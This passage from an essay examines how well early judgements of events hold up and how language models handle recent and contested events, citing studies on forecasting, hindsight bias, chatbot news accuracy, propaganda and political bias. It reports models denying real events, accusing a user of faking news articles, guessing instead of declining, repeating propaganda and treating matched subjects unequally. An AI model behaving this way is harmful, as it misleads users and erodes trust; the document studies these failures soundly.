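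Advocacy groups on both sides have continued to put pressure on Wikipedia. The Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism and supports Israel, argues in *Damage Done* that biased edits remain on Wikipedia even after the editors who made them have been banned. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) alleges a twenty-year campaign against the site. As of November 2026, the article had kept its title and still called the events a genocide in Wikipedia's own voice. It described a growing scholarly consensus and noted that some scholars disagree.

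The two sides disagree about whose dissent counts. The editors give most weight to scholars and expert bodies, while Wales also counts governments. His rule is awkward because a government accused of genocide will nearly always deny it. Turkey still denies the Armenian genocide, and Wikipedia calls it one anyway. Editors also titled an article "Rohingya genocide" years before the International Court of Justice found Myanmar responsible for genocide in November 2026, so they did not invent a special rule for Israel. But scholars have studied the Armenian case for decades, and we can't tell from the Myanmar ruling how the court will rule on Israel. The consensus about Israel is also growing but not yet stable, so Wales has a fair point that the article's first sentence makes the question sound more settled than it is.

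An encyclopedia article needs a title, and any title short enough to use will favor one side, but a chatbot doesn't have this problem. When asked whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza, it can name the bodies that have concluded that it did, give Israel's reasons for denying it, mention the scholars who dissent, and add that the court has not ruled. It should make clear which of these have examined the evidence and which have a stake, and it should not give two sides equal weight merely because governments disagree. It can also separate what happened from what to call it, as Wales asked the editors to do. By November 2026 the recorded death toll in Gaza was at least 74,700, and a user can learn that without first accepting either side's term for what happened.

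## How well early human judgements have held up

If a model withholds an early judgement, users lose something only if early judgements tend to be right. Researchers have tested a few kinds of early judgement, and their accuracy ranges from fairly good to very poor.

### Predicting what historians will find important

The most direct test uses US diplomatic cables. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) collected 1,952,029 cables that the State Department and its posts abroad exchanged between 1973 and 1979. They checked whether the cables that seemed important at the time were the ones historians later chose to publish.

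Each cable's importance at the time was scored from the labels that diplomats attached to it. Two historians who knew the period chose 22 labels and gave each a weight. A high secrecy classification raised a cable's score, for example, as did the label "Cherokee", which marked cables for the president or the secretary of state.

To measure later importance, they used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a collection that State Department historians compile decades after the events. By law it must give a thorough, accurate and reliable account of US foreign policy. It includes 1,723 of the cables, or about one in 1,130.

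Risi and colleagues scored the predictions with a measure called F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians chose, and recall is the share of chosen cables that the method flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The labels scored 0.86 out of a possible 1 on a sample in which historians had chosen half the cables, but 0.05 on the full collection, where almost every cable was routine.

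The team then trained a machine-learning model on historians' choices among the cables from 1973 to 1978, using the cables' full text as well as their labels. The table compares the two methods on the cables from 1979, of which historians chose 168.

| Method | Cables flagged | Flagged cables that historians chose | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the time | 770 | 17 (2.2%) | 151 |
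| Machine learning | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 141 |

Machine learning roughly quadrupled the F1 score on these cables, to 0.14, but still missed five in six of the cables historians chose. Some of its errors were less serious than they look, because 83 of the 173 cables it flagged wrongly concerned the same subjects as those it flagged correctly. Counting those 83 as correct would raise the score to 0.24.

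A cable flagged by the diplomats' labels was about 42 times as likely as a random one to end up in the collection. But important cables are so rare that 98% of the flags were still wrong.

One cable that the model ranked very low was part of a review of a policy against hiring gay people. Its sender treated it as an unclassified administrative matter, but scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights. Careful reading in the 1970s would not have been enough to recognize the cable's importance, because the reader also had to foresee what later historians would care about.

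The test has weaknesses. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who wasn't involved, noted in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) that a few historians used their subjective judgement to choose which cables entered the collection. Those historians can't have read all two million. The labels are also an imperfect record of what diplomats thought, since an official may classify a cable as secret because it is embarrassing.

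The study also tests only judgements of significance. A cable about a disastrous policy could enter the collection as easily as one about a wise policy, so we can't learn from the study whether anyone in 1979 could tell a wise policy from a disastrous one.

These results are compatible with the stability of early presidential rankings, which have typically moved by about four places. Scholars who rank presidents already know that every name on the list matters, so their task is more like judging the balanced sample. Someone deciding which of last week's thousands of news stories will matter in 2050 has to search something closer to the full collection.

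### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for forecasts he could score, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000, probably because most questions had three possible outcomes and the larger figure counts the probability for each one separately.

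In a typical question, Tetlock asked experts whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. They divided ten points among the three outcomes. He scored their calibration and their discrimination, which is how well they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

The experts were badly overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. We can work out what this costs with the Brier score, on which lower is better:

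- saying 0.9 about such events scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 on average;
- saying 0.7 about them scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21;
- saying 0.5 about everything also scores 0.25.

The experts' overconfidence therefore cancelled out everything they knew about these events, at least by this measure.

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome the same probability, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. But the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, so people go too far when they cite the study, as they often do, to show that experts know nothing. Collins also repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked mostly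 hard questions. Experts would have looked better if some of the questions had been easy for anyone who knew the subject.

Thinking style affected experts' accuracy, but years of experience and working in the field the question came from made no difference. Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many sources and doubted grand theories "foxes". The foxes were more accurate and better at changing their minds. After a surprise, they moved their probabilities about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, while hedgehogs moved theirs only 19% as far.

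Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the media prefer hedgehogs, confident pundits with a powerful story, and that these pundits are on average worse forecasters. A chatbot that learns about an event from the first weeks of commentary is therefore probably drawing too much on the people it should trust least. Averaging many forecasts helps because extreme errors partly cancel out. Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs.

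### What forecasting tournaments changed

Tetlock's experts were anonymous and had little reason to try hard. In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence community started a tournament in which five teams competed to forecast more than 200 events, such as changes in oil prices and in the leadership of Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

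The project's best method put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That figure slightly overstates the method's skill, since many questions become easy shortly before they resolve. The method beat the simple average of untrained forecasters working alone by 60%. Recruiting better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work in teams or prediction markets each added roughly 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35%.

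The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average the next year, as they should have if the forecasters had just been lucky. The tournament showed that people who practice, keep score and combine their views can judge political events much better than Tetlock's first experts did.

Forecasters in the tournament sometimes changed their minds too much, but changing them too little was the bigger problem. A developer who worries only about a model's judgements of recent events swinging with the headlines could easily worsen the more common human error of changing too little.

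Most of these questions resolved within a year or so, while verdicts on presidents concern decades. Long-range forecasts are hard to study because many old ones are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found when it looked for them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines some that were specific enough. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

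| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly forecast better than the others, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage. The forecasters' errors also grew over time about 2.5 times faster for questions about borders than for questions about weapons. This may be because building a bomb takes years of visible preparation, while a border can move after a sudden war. There were only 15 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists, and Tetlock and colleagues warn against treating the results as decisive.

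A more recent tournament was less encouraging. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about topics such as AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups also badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

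The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the chance of catastrophe by 2100, so the best forecasters had no shared view of the distant future for others to adopt. This weakens the case for scoring a model on claims whose outcomes become known and then trusting it on the rest, although the test had only 38 questions.

### The airborne spread of COVID-19

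Experts also have to explain events as they happen, and the early position on how COVID-19 spreads is a well-known failure. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and that these were too heavy to hang in the air.

The WHO had reasons for this view. An infected person passed the virus to two or three others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, which is certainly airborne. Most people who caught it had been close to someone who was ill. In a more careful scientific brief from the same week, the agency noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. It also acknowledged that the virus could spread through the air during some medical procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube.

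But some evidence already suggested that the virus could spread through the air. A laboratory study published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* on 17 March had found that it stayed infectious in fine airborne particles for at least three hours. The WHO reasonably objected that the researchers had made the particles with a machine, which isn't much like a cough. Researchers had also concluded years earlier that the related SARS virus spread through the air in a Hong Kong housing estate in 2003.

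On 10 March, 61 people attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State, one of them with symptoms. Of the other 60, 52 fell ill, 32 of whom tested positive, and two people died. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the outbreak the day after the WHO's post, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its investigation in May. The singers had also shared snacks and stacked chairs, so the outbreak didn't prove airborne spread, but heavy droplets alone couldn't easily explain so many infections.

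Official positions changed slowly:

- In July 2020, after 239 scientists supported an appeal to recognize airborne spread, the WHO accepted that it couldn't rule it out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.
- In October 2020, the CDC acknowledged that the virus could sometimes infect people more than six feet away.
- In spring 2021, both agencies revised their public guidance to give inhaled particles a much larger role.
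- In December 2021, the WHO used the word "airborne" in its public explanation of how the virus spreads.

Much of this change came from more evidence. Investigators found outbreaks among people who had shared air but never come close to one another, and researchers grew live virus from the air of a hospital room. Scientists also challenged an old rule that only particles smaller than five microns stay in the air, because much larger ones can float for a while. Practical concerns may have slowed the change, since hospital staff are supposed to wear high-grade masks around patients with airborne diseases, and those masks were scarce in early 2020.

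In March 2020, it was reasonable, though wrong, to think that COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets. The low average rate of spread was evidence against airborne transmission, but weaker evidence than it seemed, because a few people infected many others while most infected nobody. Infection at close range fitted both theories, since fine particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out.

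The WHO made a different kind of mistake when it called it a "FACT" that the virus was not airborne. The Chinese reports did not describe airborne transmission, but that would have been strong evidence against it only if investigators had looked for it in ways likely to find it. A message like "We think droplets are the main route, but we can't rule out airborne spread, so open a window" would have matched the evidence much better. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist at the time, told *Science* in 2022 that the agency should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier, based on the evidence available.

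This is one case, and it is famous because the experts were wrong. By contrast, Chinese health officials reported in February 2020 that COVID-19 killed old people at far higher rates than young people, and that finding held up in other countries.

### Whether later judgement is better

The choir rehearsal looks more decisive now than it did in March 2020 because readers now know how the argument ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975).

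In his first experiment, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence giving one of four possible outcomes as the true one, which for most of them was false. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. These are the average estimates for the outcome in question, from one group of students:

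| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons across four events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight than those who thought the Gurkhas had won to the detail that British officers learned caution after early defeats.

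Fischhoff acknowledged that some of this could be sensible learning. But in a second experiment, he told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They couldn't fully do this and overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, students overestimated what other people had known.

Replication results are mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from FORRT, a project that tracks whether studies replicate, lists three attempts. A 2021 study with 890 participants successfully repeated the second experiment and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Tetlock's experts provide some support from outside the laboratory, since many of them later claimed to have given higher probabilities to the events that happened than their original answers showed.

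A related problem is outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles and then rated the quality of the thinking, the decision maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. The students gave better ratings when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker.

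NewEdge Wealth, an investment firm, describes a gamble in which a man could take either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. He took the chance, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing, although he had made the same choice with the same information.

Baron and Hershey's first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision.

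Outcomes are sometimes relevant, however. Voters don't know everything a president knew, so a bad result is some evidence that he ignored a warning or failed to ask for advice. That evidence weakens as his papers become public and historians can see what he was told.

Later judges have better evidence, but they also know how events turned out and can't choose to forget it. Even complete records may not settle whether a decision was right. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock points out that people still disagreed about Harry Truman's use of atomic bombs sixty years later. Whether it was right depends on how soon Japan would have surrendered without the bombs and on how to weigh American lives against Japanese ones.

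### Which early claims deserve confidence

Early claims about what happened deserve the most confidence when they rest on measurements that others can check. Simple forecasts that a slow-moving trend will continue also have a good record, and have repeatedly matched or beaten those of experts. They fail when the pace of change shifts, as with AI.

Early causal claims deserve moderate confidence if several kinds of evidence agree, but early denials deserve less, as the COVID-19 case suggests. A model that reads "there is no evidence that this law raised prices" a month after the law passed should check whether anyone has done a study that could have found such evidence.

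Commentators' confident predictions should be treated as less certain than they sound. If a commentator with no published record says something is 90% certain, 70% is a better starting point, judging by Tetlock's experts.

Claims that a recent event is historic deserve very little confidence. The opposite claim is usually correct but not very useful. An observer who called every unflagged cable from 1979 unimportant would have been right about 99.95% of them, but would have missed 151 of the 168 cables that historians chose. A model can predict that a particular event will probably be forgotten, but it shouldn't predict with confidence which events people will remember.

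Nobody can score early judgements of whether a policy was good, but the experiments on hindsight and outcome bias suggest that waiting can make some of these judgements worse. Economists' forecasts from early 2021, before anyone knew how high inflation would go, are a better guide to whether passing the American Rescue Plan was sensible than commentary written after inflation peaked. A model asked about that decision should look for those forecasts first, and use the later inflation figures to describe the decision's effects.

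## How well language models judge recent events

A model may describe last week's events accurately, forecast sensibly what will follow, and still judge one president more harshly than another for the same conduct. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Knowing what happened

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early copy of Google's Gemini 3 that denied the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, it accused him of faking them. According to TechCrunch, he had forgotten to switch on its search tool, and it accepted the date once he did.

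On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. WIRED asked four chatbots that morning why. Claude and Gemini searched the web and described the raid, while ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that it had happened.

A model without search can only judge a report by how plausible it would have seemed before the training cutoff. Developers also train models to correct users who assume something false. For both reasons, a model is most likely to deny surprising events, which are often the ones people most want to ask about.

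Search fixes most of these denials, but many other errors remain. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems such as missing or misleading citations, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

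Those answers date from May and June 2025, and the models behind them are long out of date. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports on a 2026 study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so an answer with every fact right could still fail.

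McQue (2026) reported a lower error rate for voting logistics in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR article published just before the midterms. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and found that 14% of their October answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

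The difference between 36% and 14% isn't evidence of progress, because the questions were different. The 14% is still worrying. Election officials publish deadlines and polling hours, so a model could look up the answers to these questions, but nobody publishes an official answer on whether a law passed last month is working.

### What a search tool brings back

Retrieval also exposes a model to propaganda on the web. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested popular chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots but still rejected the falsehoods more than half the time.

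A March 2026 study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, sounds much more pessimistic. It found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of chatbots' answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda by generating reports* (2026). But it measured how often chatbots cite state-aligned media, while NPR's study measured whether they repeat falsehoods. A model that cites a Russian state agency for the Kremlin's position, and then explains why the position is false, would do badly in the foundation's study but well in NPR's.

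Chatbots do worse when a false story is so specific that hardly anyone else has written about it. A search for its details may return only the false story. A Russian influence campaign known as Storm-1516 invented stories about corruption in Ukraine, some of which named particular luxury properties abroad. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard tested ten leading models on these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

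Language models can also cite domestic propaganda. Before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT cited fake local news sites that promoted Democrats, according to an NPR investigation described in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* (Smith, 2026). As of early November, nobody had established who ran the sites.

Repeated stories in a model's data can cause the same double-counting error, and somebody may be making the copies on purpose. In an Associated Press report by Tang, the researcher Carrasco-Farré suggests that developers check their data so that a model doesn't count thousands of copies of one government's story as thousands of independent sources.

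The language of the question and the developer's country matter too. In an undated audit, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. In a 2026 NewsGuard test, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk ten false pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026).

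### Knowing how much it knows

A model that lacks an answer can admit it or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess, with a set of hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. What it calls the hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In autumn 2026 it reported these rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
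|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

These figures leave out the questions a model got right, so they aren't overall error rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% means that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not to 59% of all questions. Models with very different rates can make the same number of errors. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on five of the other ten has a rate of 50%, while one that gets 50 right and guesses wrong on five of the other 50 has a rate of 10%.

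For recent events, though, the rate is close to the measure we want. A model can't answer questions about events after its cutoff from memory, so a user who asks one with search switched off depends on getting a response that acknowledges this. On this evidence, Google's two models are much more likely to give that response than the other two.

Forecasting tests measure calibration more directly, because each question resolves and the forecasts can then be given a Brier score. The best known is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). That gap is modest, equivalent to the difference between always giving the right answer a probability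 of about 0.72 and always giving it about 0.68.

The gap between models and superforecasters has probably shrunk or closed. GPT-4.5 was already an old model by then, and the institute's trend line projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Systems built for forecasting were also doing well in open contests. One from the start-up Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup.

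If the best models now forecast as well as the best human forecasters, how much should that raise our confidence in their judgments about Biden?

A strong forecasting record should make us a good deal more confident in a model's answers to questions that later events will settle, such as whether the semiconductor factories will stay open or whether the next survey of scholars will rank Biden lower. It should raise our confidence in the model's overall verdict on Biden's presidency much less, because no later event will settle whether that verdict is right.

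A developer can train a model on thousands of resolved forecasting questions and correct it each time it is overconfident, but there is no similar set of resolved questions for judging presidents.

For many forecasting questions, a model can also start from an existing estimate. For an election, it can often find a betting market or a poll average. If it looks for something similar on whether Biden was a good president, it will find commentary, which is a much worse guide than a market.

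### Treating both sides alike

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested AI chatbots for political lean (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It gave each model more than two dozen policy questions from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

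OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of cases and only the left-leaning side in the other 43%, according to The Decoder. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

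OpenAI replied that it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't resemble normal use, in which Claude has more room for context. The objection is fair about the 30-word limit, because a model that would normally give both sides may have room for only one. But Gemini fit both sides within the same limit.

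By contrast, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. But most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so the figure would be tiny even if ChatGPT slanted a large share of its political answers. Someone who asks about a president should care about the rate among political answers.

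The Post's method counts an answer as neutral if it includes something from each side. That is reasonable for the death penalty, where people disagree about values. But if the evidence strongly favored one position, the method would count a model as slanted unless it also included the weaker one. Gemini was the only model to offer both sides on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and the scoring can't settle whether that was a good answer.

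In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, a model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a statistical classifier to distinguish the model's passages for the position from those against it, then used the classifier to locate the neutral passages between the two sides. They called the average location the model's neutral point. This method let them measure neutrality without deciding for themselves where the middle is.

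The neutral point depended much more on the language of the prompt than on the model. For AI regulation, the spread across languages was about three times the spread across models, and the other topics showed a similar pattern. In terms of variance, which squares the differences, language mattered about five times as much as the model. No language shifted the neutral point in the same direction on every topic, so a developer can't fix this by applying one correction per language.

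A user who compares ChatGPT with Gemini in English is therefore looking at the smaller difference. The wording of the request makes a larger difference than either the model or the language. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variation lay between differently worded prompts for the same model, language and topic, so a screenshot of one answer is very poor evidence of what a chatbot generally writes.

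Their measure only penalizes changes from one language to another. This is useful when the evidence is lopsided, because a model that leaned towards the stronger evidence in every language would pass. But a model with the same bias in every language would pass too.

They also separately tested whether models give equal help to requests from opposing sides, and an AI judge found unequal help in 14.5% of pairs. Rates were highest for gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction for every model. On climate change, some of the imbalance could reflect the state of the science and some a political preference about what to do, but the test can't separate the two.

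*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality as equal treatment of matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point indictment when asked to criticize Christianity. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. Each reply is defensible by itself, so a reader would notice the difference only by comparing them.

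The models were scored on two scales. Sentiment consistency is how evenly a model uses tone, caveats and skepticism across a pair of requests, and helpfulness consistency is how fully it answers both. Both scales are needed because a model could score well on sentiment consistency by hedging everything, and on helpfulness consistency by writing whatever propaganda the user wants.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
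|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Google's and OpenAI's models scored at opposite ends of the Post's test but almost the same here. The two tests may have used different versions of the models, but more likely, offering both sides of a policy question is a different skill from criticizing two religions equally harshly.

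The last two rows show the effect of consistency training. Phan and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B, a small open model, for balanced and helpful answers on roughly 500 prompts of each type. It then beat every leading model they tested. Some of that lead is to be expected, because they trained and scored it by much the same standard, but it also improved on tests that other researchers designed.

Phan and colleagues say that a strong opinion isn't a bias if the model applies the same standard to everyone. Their training method, however, rewards the model most for landing midway between a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning answer, which another AI model writes for each topic. This does little harm on gun control. But if the topic were the American Rescue Plan, and one answer claimed that it had no effect on prices while the other claimed that it caused all the inflation, the model would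 get the highest reward for a position halfway between two claims that no economist's estimate supports.

The matched pairs cause a similar problem. A test that paired Lincoln with Buchanan would penalize a model for writing more warmly about one than the other.

The research group Just Facts takes the opposite approach and scores accuracy. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions designed to draw out falsehoods popular on the left or the right (*Artificial Ignorance*, Issues & Insights, 2026). One question was what share of US households with children have a child who goes hungry on an average day. This method works even when the evidence favors one side, provided the answer key is right. But whoever writes the key also chooses which falsehoods to test, and there is usually no answer key for a recent event.

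| Test | What counts as neutral | Result if the evidence favors one side |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul | Including a position from the left and one from the right | Penalizes giving only the stronger position |
| Amayuelas and colleagues (neutral point) | Writing from the same point between the two sides in every language | No penalty for following the evidence, if the model does so in every language |
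| Phan and colleagues | Giving matched subjects the same tone, scrutiny and help | Penalizes harsher treatment of the worse record |
| Just Facts | Repeating few falsehoods from either side | No penalty for following the evidence, if the answer key is right |

For a recent president, these tests are best used to flag answers for review. If a model describes Biden's pardon of his son and a seemingly comparable pardon by Trump in very different terms, someone should look at why. The model may be biased, or the two pardons may not be comparable.

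### Handling contested history

Some disputes about the past persist because a government promotes a false account. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) presents HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, it includes a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one that a government or movement has promoted. The researchers had models write about each event in 11 formats, such as a newspaper article, a museum label or a policy brief. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the factual or the revisionist account.

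They ran the test twice. Neutral prompts only asked for the text, while leading prompts told the model to write the revisionist version.

| Model | Not factual, neutral prompts | Not factual, leading prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 11% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 32% | 97% |

All five models are small or medium-sized and date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models would probably do better on the neutral prompts. The judges' ratings also differed widely, with one rating 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers as not factual and another 28%. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts.

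Some of the failures look more like ignorance than revisionism. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and Soviet officials hid it. When the prompt asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident that year, without naming Kyshtym, one model invented a dam burst that killed hundreds of people.

The right-hand column is hard to interpret. A model that writes a revisionist speech when told to is following instructions, and OpenAI's rules explicitly allow a model to argue one side on request. A museum label is different because visitors will take it as fact. Neither column covers the case in between, where a user seems to want information but asks a question that assumes the verdict, such as "Why was Biden the worst president in history?"

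The design also can't be used for fresh events, because it needs a factual account to compare against. In the autumn of 1957, a model with a perfect search tool would have found nothing about the Kyshtym nuclear accident, because Soviet officials had not disclosed it.

### ChatGPT on Trump and Hitler

Some of the most publicized tests of models on recent leaders come from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative campaign group. In July 2025 it asked seven chatbots a question similar to the Biden one, "Answer in one word: Is [Donald Trump] a good [president]?", and repeated it with other leaders' names and titles. DeepSeek called most of the leaders "controversial", "complex" or "subjective" and refused to answer about Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong, according to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*. The refusals are revealing, but the other answers are less so because one word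 leaves no room for reasons or doubt, and "complex" may be the best single word available.

In September 2026 the MRC published *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler* (Pariseau, 2026). It reported that AI models placed Trump among the greatest threats to democracy, slightly below Hitler, and attributed the gap to American institutions having "constrained" him. OpenAI replied that this "shouldn't happen and is not how the model is trained to behave", and that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default". The MRC pointed out that OpenAI hadn't denied the findings.

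*OpenAI's ChatGPT pivots after previously putting Trump alongside Putin as top threats* (Flood, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answer changed after Fox News asked about the report. OpenAI may have intervened, but the answer may also have changed without any intervention, since models' answers vary so much with small changes in wording. To tell which happened, someone would have had to ask exactly the same question many times both before and after the inquiry.

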